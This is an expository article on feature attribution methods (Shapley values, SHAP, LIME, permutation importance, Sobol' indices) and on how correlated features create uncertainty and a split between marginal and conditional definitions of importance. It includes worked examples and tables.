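# Showing uncertainty in feature attributions when features are correlated

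## Feature attributions, correlated features and the sources of uncertainty

A prediction model takes a list of measurements, called features, and returns a number. For example, it might take a patient's age, weight and blood pressure and return a probability of heart disease. In a small linear model, it is easy to see what each feature does because each has a single coefficient. Neural networks and forests of several hundred decision trees have no such simple summary, so researchers have proposed dozens of methods to provide one. These methods compute feature attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input contributed. A local attribution concerns one prediction, such as why a particular patient got 0.8, while a global attribution concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

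Most readers see attributions as a bar chart with one bar per feature, sorted from longest to shortest and coloured by the direction of the effect. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that diagnoses flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor who sees this can judge whether to believe the model. Such charts can be very useful for spotting a model's flaws. The paper also examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The chart showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

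The chart doesn't show how firmly the data support the length of each bar. This matters most when features are correlated, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together along a straight line, as height and weight do. Near-collinearity is the extreme case, in which one feature is almost a linear function of others. Dividing credit between two features requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't, and nearly collinear data contain hardly any such cases.

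### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. They treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The formula needs a separately defined value function, v(S), which gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. When no features are known, v(∅) is the average prediction, and when all of them are known, v is the actual prediction.

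Now introduce the features one at a time and credit each with the change in v when it enters. The credit depends on the order of entry, so average it over all possible orders. For M features, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, write the credit of feature j as

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

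φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default on average, 16% when only the applicant's income is known, 14% when only the debts are known, and 24% when both are known. Income adds 6 points if it enters first and 10 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. Debts add 4 points if they enter first and 8 if they enter second, so their Shapley value is 6. The two values add up to 14 points, the gap between this applicant's 24% and the average of 10%.

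Shapley values always add up to the total being divided. Shapley proved that no other division of the credit has this property while also giving equal credit to players who contribute equally, no credit to players who never change anything, and consistent credit when two games are added together. But the theorem takes the value function v as given, so it doesn't determine which v to use for a prediction model.

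### SHAP, LIME and permutation importance

SHAP is the family of methods that explain model predictions with Shapley values. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features S. An exact calculation needs every subset of features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, samples subsets and estimates the attributions with a weighted regression. It fills in the unknown features with values from other rows of the data, as if all features were independent. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is then its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, βⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ).

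LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, generates many altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the attributions. They differ slightly in meaning from SHAP's. Aas and colleagues explain that when a model predicts a driver's probability of crashing, Shapley values account for the difference between that driver and the average of all drivers, while LIME accounts for the difference between that driver and similar drivers.

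Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, is a global measure of how much a model's error grows when one column of the data is shuffled and the others are left alone. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio, so 2 means the error doubles and 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. Shuffling breaks the feature's link with the outcome, as intended, but it also breaks its links with the other features, which can create impossible combinations. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model still makes predictions for such people, but no data constrained those predictions.

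### Two identical features

Suppose a dataset contains the same quantity twice, so that x₂ = x₁ in every row, and the outcome is twice that quantity plus some noise. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make the same prediction for every row, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them. If the quantity averages 1, the average prediction is 2. For a person whose value is 3, all three models predict 6, which leaves 4 units of credit to divide between the two features. The SHAP columns in the table come from the linear formula above. The permutation columns show how much the squared error grows when that feature is shuffled, if the quantity has a variance of 1.

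| Model | Prediction | SHAP, x₁ | SHAP, x₂ | Permutation, x₁ | Permutation, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2x₂ | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Other models that predict equally well can give much more extreme attributions than these three. Any model of the form a·x₁ + (2 − a)·x₂ fits the data equally well, including 100x₁ − 98x₂, which yields attributions of +200 and −196. The data determine the total attribution but do not constrain how it is split between the two features. With permutation importance, even the total varies, from 8 for the first two models to 4 for the third.

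*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) extends the example. The outcome is unrelated to either copy, and the model is x₁ − x₂, which is always zero. Its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, so x₁ gets an importance of 2 even though it carries no information about the outcome.

Real features are rarely exact copies, but nearly identical ones cause the same problem. If two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the predictions 2x₁ and 2x₂ differ by a mean square of 0.08, which is 2% of the predictions' variance of 4. A difference that small is easy to miss in a noisy dataset of ordinary size. The problem also occurs in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a survey of 77 public datasets in which 68% showed unstable rankings, meaning that retraining the same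 kind of model with a different random seed could change which feature ranked as more important.

### Five sources of uncertainty

One error bar per attribution is not enough, because an attribution can have at least five sources of uncertainty, and they call for different remedies.

The most ordinary source of uncertainty is random sampling while computing the explanation. Kernel SHAP samples subsets of features and background rows, LIME samples altered inputs, and permutation importance depends on how the values are shuffled. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe an applicant, Alice, rejected by a credit model. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same model and application, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. Averaging over more samples shrinks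 this uncertainty towards zero but takes more computing time.

More computation does not settle which of several equally accurate models to use. The literature calls such a group of models the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues note that one analyst's model may rely on entirely different information from another's while fitting the data almost equally well. Which model an analyst ends up with can depend on a random seed or a technical setting. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the lasso, a regression method that favours few non-zero coefficients, tends to pick some members of a correlated group and drop the rest, while the elastic net, which also penalises squared coefficients, spreads the weight across the group. With the identical features, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ give the same predictions, but their squared coefficients sum to 2 and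 4 respectively, so the penalty alone selects the even split.

The relative size of these two sources varies. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explanation seed separately. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on datasets of a few hundred rows, while the sampling inside SHAP changed them more on datasets of about 45,000 rows.

Finite data is a source of uncertainty distinct from the choice among models, though the two are hard to separate in practice. Even if a single model were best for the whole population, an analyst with a thousand rows could not identify it exactly, and a different thousand rows would have produced a somewhat different fit. In *But Are You Sure?* (2023), Marx, Park and colleagues trained networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that the uncertainty in each pixel's attribution fell as the number of images grew.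 The rows used to compute the explanation are also a sample. For permutation importance, *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) reports that the limited number of these rows contributes more variance than the randomness of the shuffles.

Another source of uncertainty is the unknown distribution of the features. Even an analyst who understands the model completely may be unable to compute v(S), because this requires knowing how the missing features are distributed given the known ones. Aas and colleagues remark that this distribution "seldom is known", and that Kernel SHAP avoids the problem by assuming independence. More rows of data reduce this uncertainty, but slowly when the features are strongly correlated, because the estimate depends on the few rows where they don't follow their usual relationship.

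The choice of definition can change the attributions even when nobody has made an error. In the earlier example, where the model is 2x₁ and x₂ = x₁, the attributions depend on how the value function fills in unknown features, even if we know the model, the distribution and the exact value of every sum. A marginal attribution fills them in without regard to the known features, which gives x₁ 4 and x₂ 0. A conditional attribution fills them in from their distribution given the known features. Knowing either copy is then as good as knowing both, so v({1}), v({2}) and v({1,2}) are all 6, and each feature gets 2. Sundararajan and Najmi show in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that, despite the uniqueness theorem, there are many Shapley values, which differ in how they use the model and the data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude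 from their survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

The 4 and the 2 are correct answers to two different questions, not noisy estimates of one true credit, so a billion more rows would return 4 and 2 again. Assigning a probability to each value would require a fact that the investigator does not know and that evidence could bear on, and here there is no such fact. Averaging them gives 3, which is not the answer to either question. An analyst may be unsure which question suits the purpose at hand, but settling that requires thinking about the purpose, because the dataset cannot help.

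### Intervals, coverage and the bootstrap

Once the definition is fixed, standard statistical methods apply to the estimand, the exact quantity that the analyst wants to estimate. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure designed to produce ranges that contain the estimand in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Coverage is the share in which they actually do. Both shares describe the procedure over repeated studies, because any single interval either contains the estimand or misses it.

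Coverage can be measured only in a simulation, where the correct answer is known. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, therefore generated datasets of 1,000 rows from equations they had written themselves, computed nominal 95% intervals for permutation importance and SHAP, repeated this 1,000 times, and counted how often the intervals contained the target value. That target was the average explanation over many refitted models, so if the learning method was biased, the intervals could have good coverage and still miss the importance under the true equation.

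The bootstrap approximates repeating the study when only one dataset is available. The analyst draws rows at random with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the original, then refits the model and recomputes the attribution, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the spread across real studies, but it tends to be too small because the resampled datasets share many rows. Golchian and Wright found generally poor coverage for confidence intervals computed without correcting for this overlap. The usual correction replaces the factor 1/k in the variance of an average over k refits with 1/k + n_test/n_train, where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training rows. With 15 refits and a test set half the size of the training set, this makes the interval nearly three times as wide. The correction improves the intervals, but it is strictly valid only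 under assumptions that often fail.

Resampling can also misstate a feature's importance consistently across subsamples, and correlation makes this worse. Marx and colleagues simulated three features, of which the first two were highly correlated and only the first affected the outcome. They drew 100 subsamples from one dataset and explained the best-fitting linear model for each. The models consistently understated the importance of the first feature. A likely reason is that all the subsamples share the chance patterns of the original dataset, and when features are nearly collinear, a small chance pattern shifts a lot of credit between them.

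A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. A 95% credible interval then contains the quantity with 95% probability, given the data and the prior. This is closer to what most people want an interval to mean, but it depends on the prior. The prior's influence usually fades as rows are added, but when two features are identical, it never fades for the split of credit between them, because the data only provide information about their total.

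### Auditing a model and learning about the world

The right interval depends on what the explanation is for. Marx and colleagues distinguish model auditing from scientific inquiry. In their example, auditing means asking how surface temperature in a climate model depends on CO₂ emissions, while scientific inquiry means asking how CO₂ emissions explain the planet's surface temperature.

An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs an audit of the particular model the bank used, even if an equally accurate model would have relied on other features. A biologist searching for genes that influence drug response does not care about the particular model, as Chen and colleagues observe, since many others might represent the biology equally well. Inquiry like the biologist's also needs a more exact question than "is this feature important?". Ewald and colleagues distinguish whether a biomarker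 is associated with a disease on its own from whether it adds anything once the doctor has all the other biomarkers, and they stress that no single importance score can measure both. If two identical biomarkers predict the disease, each is associated with it, but neither adds anything once the doctor has the other.

The two purposes can lead to very different intervals from the same data. An auditor of the model 2x₁ who uses the marginal definition and knows the feature's average gets an attribution of exactly 4 for x₁, so the interval is a single point. A scientist with the same data also has to allow for 2x₂ and every mixture of the two, so the interval runs from 0 to 4 if negative coefficients are ruled out and is unbounded otherwise. It is not always clear which of the two intervals a published method gives. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning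 Models* (2020) warns that existing intervals and tests for permutation importance assume a fixed model, and recommends computing the importance over several model fits when the goal is to study the relationship itself.

| Source of uncertainty | What reduces it | In an audit | In scientific inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the computation | More computing | Present | Present |
| Choice among equally accurate models | Data in which the correlated features come apart | Absent, since the model is fixed | Present |
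| Finite data | More rows | Present only in the rows used for explaining | Present in training as well |
| Unknown distribution of the features | More rows, above all with rare combinations | Present | Present |
| Choice of definition | A decision about the purpose | Outside any interval | Outside any interval |

Confusing the two purposes has practical consequences. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues describe an anonymised case from motor insurance. A data scientist had several models that predicted claims with nearly equal accuracy. In some of them, past accidents lowered the predicted risk for certain drivers. She and a domain expert found this implausible, discarded those models, and deployed one that did not use driving history. It rated a larger share of new customers as low risk, and she withdrew it early because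 she suspected it was missing the dangerous ones. She had computed the explanations with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees that needs little or no random sampling, so repeated runs on any one model would have given nearly the same explanations. The explanations differed between models, and she treated this as a reason to choose the model whose explanation looked sensible.

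## Two definitions of importance and how correlation separates them

The marginal and conditional definitions can be written as formulas. Let x_S be the known values for the person whose prediction we want to explain, and let X_R stand for the remaining features, which vary from person to person. The two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

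where E is the average over the population. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that a man is two metres tall. The marginal average pairs his height with everyone's weight, including the weights of people who are 1.5 metres tall. The conditional average uses only the weights of people who are about two metres tall. If height and weight were independent, the two averages would be equal. Some authors call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational.

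The marginal version is easy to compute because it only requires filling in unknown features from other rows, as Kernel SHAP does. Each set of filled-in values comes from a single row, so the values keep their links to each other and lose only their links to the known features. Some earlier work drew every unknown feature separately, which breaks those links too. Sundararajan and Najmi show in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that this changes the answer. If two features are both 0 in half the rows and both 1 in the other half, the model x₁·x₂ has an average output of 0.5 on real rows but 0.25 when the features are drawn separately.

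### Samplers for the conditional definition

The conditional version needs a model of the features themselves, and Aas and colleagues proposed several. The simplest assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. The analyst estimates the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ from the training data. Given the known values, the unknown features are then also normal, with

mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

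covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

The analyst draws values from this distribution, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. When S contains two nearly collinear features, small errors in the estimated covariances cause large errors in the inverse Σ_SS⁻¹ and therefore in the result.

Many real features are skewed, so the second sampler uses a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's distribution and assumes normality only in how the features depend on each other. The sampler converts each feature value to a normal score based on its rank in the data, samples the unknown scores with the formulas above, and converts them back to the original scale.

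The third sampler makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. It measures the distance D between the person and every training row, using only the known features, and gives each row the weight exp(−D²/2σ²). It then averages the model's output over the rows with the largest weights, using their values for the unknown features. With a small bandwidth σ, the average depends on a handful of close rows and is noisy, while a large σ lets in rows that don't resemble the person. As σ grows without limit, all rows count equally and the method becomes Kernel SHAP again. A badly chosen bandwidth can therefore produce numbers that lie between the two definitions.

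Aas and colleagues tested these samplers on simulated data. With three equally correlated normal features and a linear model, every sampler beat Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, Kernel SHAP's mean absolute error was 1.18, against 0.53 for the copula, 0.38 for the normal sampler and 0.31 for the weighted rows. The lowest error, 0.20, came from using weighted rows when at most three features were known and the normal sampler otherwise. No sampler was most accurate in every setting. The "true" values in these tests were conditional Shapley values, so the tests show how closely each method approximates the conditional definition, not whether the marginal definition is wrong.

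Computation is another difficulty. With M features there are 2^M sets S, and each may need its own conditional distribution, so 30 features could require over a billion. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, trained a single neural network that can sample the unknown features given any set of known ones. It was more accurate than the earlier samplers in many of their simulations.

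### A worked example

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) compares the two definitions using the model f = 2x₁ + x₃. The features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The model does not use x₂, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The third feature, x₃, is independent of both.

We first compute the value functions, leaving out x₃ for now. If we know x₁, the prediction is 2x₁ under both definitions. If we know only x₂, the marginal definition uses the overall average of x₁, which is 0, so the prediction is 0. The conditional definition uses the average of x₁ among people with that value of x₂, which is 0.8x₂, so the prediction is 1.6x₂.

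Global importance can be measured by variance explained, which is how much the known features reduce the mean squared error of guessing the model's output. When nothing is known, that error is the variance of f, 4 + 1 = 5. When x₂ is known, the conditional guess of 1.6x₂ leaves an error of 4(1 − 0.8²) + 1 = 2.44, so x₂ explains 2.56. The marginal guess is still 0, so under the marginal definition x₂ explains nothing.

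| Known features | Marginal prediction | Variance explained | Conditional prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2x₁ | 4 | 2x₁ | 4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1.6x₂ | 2.56 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2x₁ | 4 | 2x₁ | 4 |

Learning x₃ as well adds 1 to the variance explained in every row, so x₃ has an importance of 1 under both definitions, whatever the order. That leaves only two orders to consider for the other features, x₁ before x₂ and x₂ before x₁.

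Marginal, x₁: ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 0) = 4

Marginal, x₂: ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 0

Conditional, x₁: ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 2.56) = 2.72

Conditional, x₂: ½(2.56 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 1.28

Both sets of scores add up to 5. In sensitivity analysis, the conditional scores go by the name of Shapley effects.

The same steps with a general correlation ρ give conditional scores of 4 − 2ρ² for x₁ and 2ρ² for x₂. The marginal scores stay at 4 and 0 for every ρ.

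| Correlation | Marginal, x₁ | Marginal, x₂ | Conditional, x₁ | Conditional, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 3.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 2.72 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

The gap between the two definitions grows with the square of the correlation, so the choice of definition has little effect at a correlation of 0.3 and a large one at 0.99. The choice can also change the order of features in a bar chart, because the marginal definition always ranks x₃ above x₂, while the conditional definition ranks x₂ higher once the correlation passes 0.71.

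Local attributions differ in the same way. Under the marginal definition, x₁ receives 2x₁ and x₂ receives nothing, while under the conditional definition, x₁ receives 2x₁ − 0.8x₂ and x₂ receives 0.8x₂. For someone with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the conditional attributions are 1.2 and 0.8. If x₁ is still 1 but x₂ = −1, they are 2.8 and −0.8. The attribution to x₁ is larger in this case because x₁ is high even though the low x₂ made a low value more likely.

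### The dispute over the two definitions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and treated Kernel SHAP's independence assumption as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the correct definition, and that replacing it with a more accurate conditional estimate makes SHAP worse.

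The argument for the marginal value function is causal. It rests on a distinction between a person's real features and the numbers fed into the algorithm. The real features may influence each other, but we know that only the inputs cause the algorithm's output. We can therefore find out what an input does by setting it to a value and leaving the others alone, as in an experiment. The unknown inputs then keep their usual distribution, so the average output is E[f(x_S, X_R)], which is the marginal value function. If we only observe that x₁ is high, x₂ tends to be high too, and the change in output mixes the effects of both. The argument needs no assumptions about what causes what outside the computer.

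Janzing and colleagues also object that the conditional version can credit a feature that the model ignores, such as x₂ in the worked example. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which guarantees zero credit only to players who never change the value function v. Although x₂ has no effect on the model f, learning x₂ changes v because it carries information about x₁.

Conditional attributions can mislead an auditor. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a fairness review that requires a model to ignore some feature. The model complies, but the feature's conditional attribution is still large, so the reviewer wrongly concludes that the model broke the rule. They saw the same pattern in a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, where a lasso regression used three of the ten features but the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven as well.

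They also found that the conditional version is unreliable when data are sparse. If the analyst estimates it by averaging over the training rows that match the person exactly, and each of the person's values occurs nowhere else in the data, the first feature to enter identifies the person completely and receives all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same attribution. Counting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be to count. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example with three independent features in which the person's values are 3, −3 and 10. Some conditional estimators credit the third feature more than the first, even if the model ignores the third, because few rows have a value near 10.

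The main objection to the marginal definition is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, as permutation importance does. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks learned the relationship, but permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight. Linear regression on the same data gave the correct order.

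To find the cause, they trained random forests on an outcome that depended only on x₁, with x₂ correlated with x₁ at 0.9. The data lie along a diagonal, and shuffling x₂ creates points in the two empty corners. For those points, a tree predicts an average from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where its splits fall. The prediction therefore changes when x₂ changes, which makes x₂ look important. Neural networks have a different problem. When a hundred of them were trained on such data, their predictions differed from each other far more in the empty corners than near the diagonal. SHAP's marginal attributions carry the same risk, as Borgonovo and colleagues stress, because they also combine values from different people.

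This objection doesn't apply to the worked example, because f is exactly 2x₁ + x₃ everywhere, including at implausible points. It matters for flexible models fitted to data, such as the forest. The forest's odd behaviour in the corners is a real property of the model, as an auditor might point out, but it is a strange basis for explaining a decision because no applicant will ever be there.

The conditional version depends only on the model's predictions for realistic inputs, so two models that agree on all of those inputs get the same attributions. For example, when the correlation is 0.99, the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ make almost the same predictions. The marginal scores are 4 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 4 for the second, while the conditional scores are 2.04 and 1.96 for the first and 1.96 and 2.04 for the second. This stability helps a scientist who doesn't care which of the two models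 the software happened to pick, but it is a defect for an auditor, who can barely tell from the scores which feature the model uses.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, compare two cases with the same model, f = x₁. In a court, x₁ is whether a convict has reoffended before and x₂ is race. The convict wants to know whether the model uses race, so the marginal attribution of zero to race is right. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity. They argue that obesity should get some credit for the predicted heart attack risk, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

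The court example is convincing, but the hospital example is weaker because it depends on a causal claim about weight and heart rate, and conditional attributions reflect only association. If a third factor caused both obesity and a high heart rate, obesity would get the same attribution, but losing weight might not help. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but they use conditional attributions because the causal knowledge is often unavailable.

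I therefore see neither version as better in general. Gnasso, who works with the conditional version, also describes the two as different estimands. The marginal version fits questions about which inputs the model uses, and the conditional version fits questions about which features carry information about its output.

### Decorrelating the features first

Changing the shuffling method doesn't fully solve the problem. Borgonovo and colleagues convert the features to normal scores, then shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. If a Gaussian copula describes the features, the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. But the resulting scores measure only the information unique to each feature. In the worked example the scores, halved to put them on the variance scale, are 4(1 − 0.8²) = 1.44 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for x₃. They add up to 2.44,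 so more than half of the variance of 5 is not attributed to any feature. If x₁ and x₂ were identical, both would score zero however heavily the model relied on them.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, want to credit shared information without running the model on implausible inputs. Their method converts the features into new variables that are independent of each other, measures the importance of each new variable, and passes that importance back to the original features according to how strongly each one responds to the new variable.

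For normal features and a linear model, this can be done by hand. In the worked example, we can write the correlated pair in terms of two independent variables with variance 1:

x₁ = 0.894z₁ + 0.447z₂

x₂ = 0.447z₁ + 0.894z₂

The squared coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2, so each feature has variance 1, and the correlation is 2 × 0.894 × 0.447 = 0.8, as required. The model becomes 1.789z₁ + 0.894z₂ + x₃, which gives z₁ an importance of 3.2, z₂ an importance of 0.8 and x₃ an importance of 1. Passing the credit back with the squared coefficients as weights gives

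x₁: 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.72

x₂: 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28

These are exactly the conditional Shapley scores, but the match depends on how the correlated features are turned into independent ones, and there are many ways to do that. As the correlation approaches 1, the construction above gives each feature a score of 2. Du and colleagues also work through a case in which the features are identical, using the shared quantity as one new variable and unrelated noise as the other. With the model 2x₁, this construction gives each feature a score of 4, so the scores add up to twice the variance they are meant to explain. Du and colleagues describe their method as a family of estimands, with a different target for each way of constructing the new variables. The method therefore adds to the list of definitions without settling which of the first two to use.

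### Can an error bar show the disagreement?

Drawing the importance of x₂ as a bar with whiskers from 0 to 1.28 would be a mistake, because more data wouldn't shrink the whiskers. Gnasso applied both definitions to the same 60 simulated datasets of 500 rows. The conditional intervals for x₂ excluded zero in all 60 datasets, and the marginal intervals did so in 5%, about the false alarm rate expected if the true value is zero. The two analyses reached opposite conclusions about x₂, each correct under its own definition.

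Separate whiskers would also let readers combine values that can't occur together, because switching definitions changes all the bars at once. The whiskers for x₁ would run from 2.72 to 4, so a reader could pair 4 for x₁ with 1.28 for x₂. With the 1 for x₃, these add up to 6.28, although the total variance is only 5.

Averaging the definitions gives 3.36, 0.64 and 1. As with the identical features, the average is the wrong answer to both questions. An auditor who sees 0.64 will conclude that the model uses x₂, which is false, while a scientist who wants to know how informative x₂ is will get half the right figure. Checking Shapley's axioms won't reveal the problem. The numbers add up to 5 and satisfy the axioms, because the average of two value functions is itself a value function. Weighting the average by how likely each reader is to want each definition doesn't help, since it is much easier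 to ask the reader which one they want.

Showing both sets of scores side by side is much better, because the difference between them is zero for independent features and grows with correlation. Aas and colleagues saw this in a model of mortgage default with 28 features. Kernel SHAP and their conditional method gave similar attributions to two features that were almost independent of the rest, and very different ones to two strongly dependent features. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. On real data, though, errors in the conditional sampler may cause some of the difference.

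Michiels and colleagues combine the two definitions in one chart by splitting each conditional attribution into a direct part and a part that works through other features. In the worked example, the whole attribution of x₂, 0.8x₂, is indirect, so the chart shows that the model doesn't use x₂. However, the direct part for x₁ is 2x₁ − 0.8x₂, not the marginal value of 2x₁, so the direct parts can't replace marginal attributions.

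The chart's title should state the question it answers, whichever version an analyst chooses. A marginal chart could be titled "How much does the output change when we change this input alone?" and a conditional one "How much does this feature reveal about the output?" The label "SHAP values" is not enough, because the term is used for both. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default. Without distinct titles, side-by-side panels also look like two attempts to measure the same thing.

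When readers share one purpose, such as the convict's, one chart with a clear title is enough. When their purposes differ, I would show one chart per definition, each with error bars for the uncertainty that more data can reduce. Comparing the two definitions also helps check whether a ranking depends on which one is used. In the worked example, x₁ ranks above x₂ under both definitions at any correlation below 1, so a chart can present that order without qualification. The order of x₂ and x₃ depends on the definition, and the chart should note this.

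## Sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs and bounds for unknown distributions

Long before SHAP existed, engineers were measuring how much each input to a simulation affects its output. A simulation of a dam, for example, needs the strength of the soil and the height of the flood, which nobody knows exactly. Engineers therefore give the inputs a probability distribution, run the simulation on many draws and study how much the output varies. Global sensitivity analysis, a branch of uncertainty quantification, divides the output's variance among the inputs. Smith, Acquesta and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis* that LIME and SHAP have much the same aim for prediction models.

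The variance comes from differences between cases, such as loan applicants. A 60% share for income means that income accounts for much of the variation in the predictions. The 60% is an estimate, so it needs its own error bar.

### Sobol' indices

The standard measures carry the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The first-order index of an input is the share of the output's variance that disappears, on average, once we learn that input:

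Sⱼ = Var( E[f | xⱼ] ) / Var(f)

The total index is the share that remains when we know every other input:

Tⱼ = E[ Var( f | all inputs except xⱼ ) ] / Var(f)

With independent inputs, first-order and total indices differ only because of interactions. For example, if f = x₁·x₂ and both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the best guess of f stays at 0 after learning either input alone, so both first-order indices are 0. Both total indices are 1, because knowing only one input leaves all the variance, on average. First-order indices leave interactions out, while total indices count each interaction once for every input involved. If the model has no interactions, each set of indices adds up to 1.

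Correlation breaks this even without interactions. In the worked example, f = 2x₁ + x₃ has variance 5, and x₂, which f does not use, has correlation 0.8 with x₁.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1.44/5 = 0.29 |
| x₂ | 2.56/5 = 0.51 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Sum | 1.51 | 0.49 |

The first-order indices double-count the information that x₁ and x₂ share, and the total indices leave it out, so neither set divides the variance into shares that sum to 1. The first-order indices can also sum to less than 1 and the total indices to more. For the model x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of −0.5, the formulas in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) give first-order indices that sum to 0.5 and total indices that sum to 1.5.

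The indices are still useful for their original purpose. Iooss and Prieur interpret the first-order and total indices together. If an input has a positive first-order index but a total index of zero, as x₂ does, it matters only through its correlation with other inputs. But a low total index is ambiguous when inputs are nearly collinear. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the example of the model x₁ + x₂ with perfectly correlated inputs. Both total indices are 0, although the model uses both inputs, because either one makes the other redundant. Refitting a model without one feature and measuring the increase in squared error has the same problem, because that increase estimates the total index before division by the variance.

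### Shapley effects

One way to get shares that add up is to extend the variance decomposition to dependent inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe two defects of this approach. It can give an input negative importance, which ranks it below an input that the function doesn't use. It also requires the distribution to meet a condition that correlated normal inputs always violate.

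Shapley values avoid both problems. In 2014, Art Owen proposed explained variance, v(S) = Var(E[f | x_S]), as the value function for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum extended the idea to dependent inputs in 2016 and called the resulting values Shapley effects. These effects are never negative, because learning another input cannot reduce the explained variance, and they add up to 1 after division by Var(f). In the worked example they are 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20.

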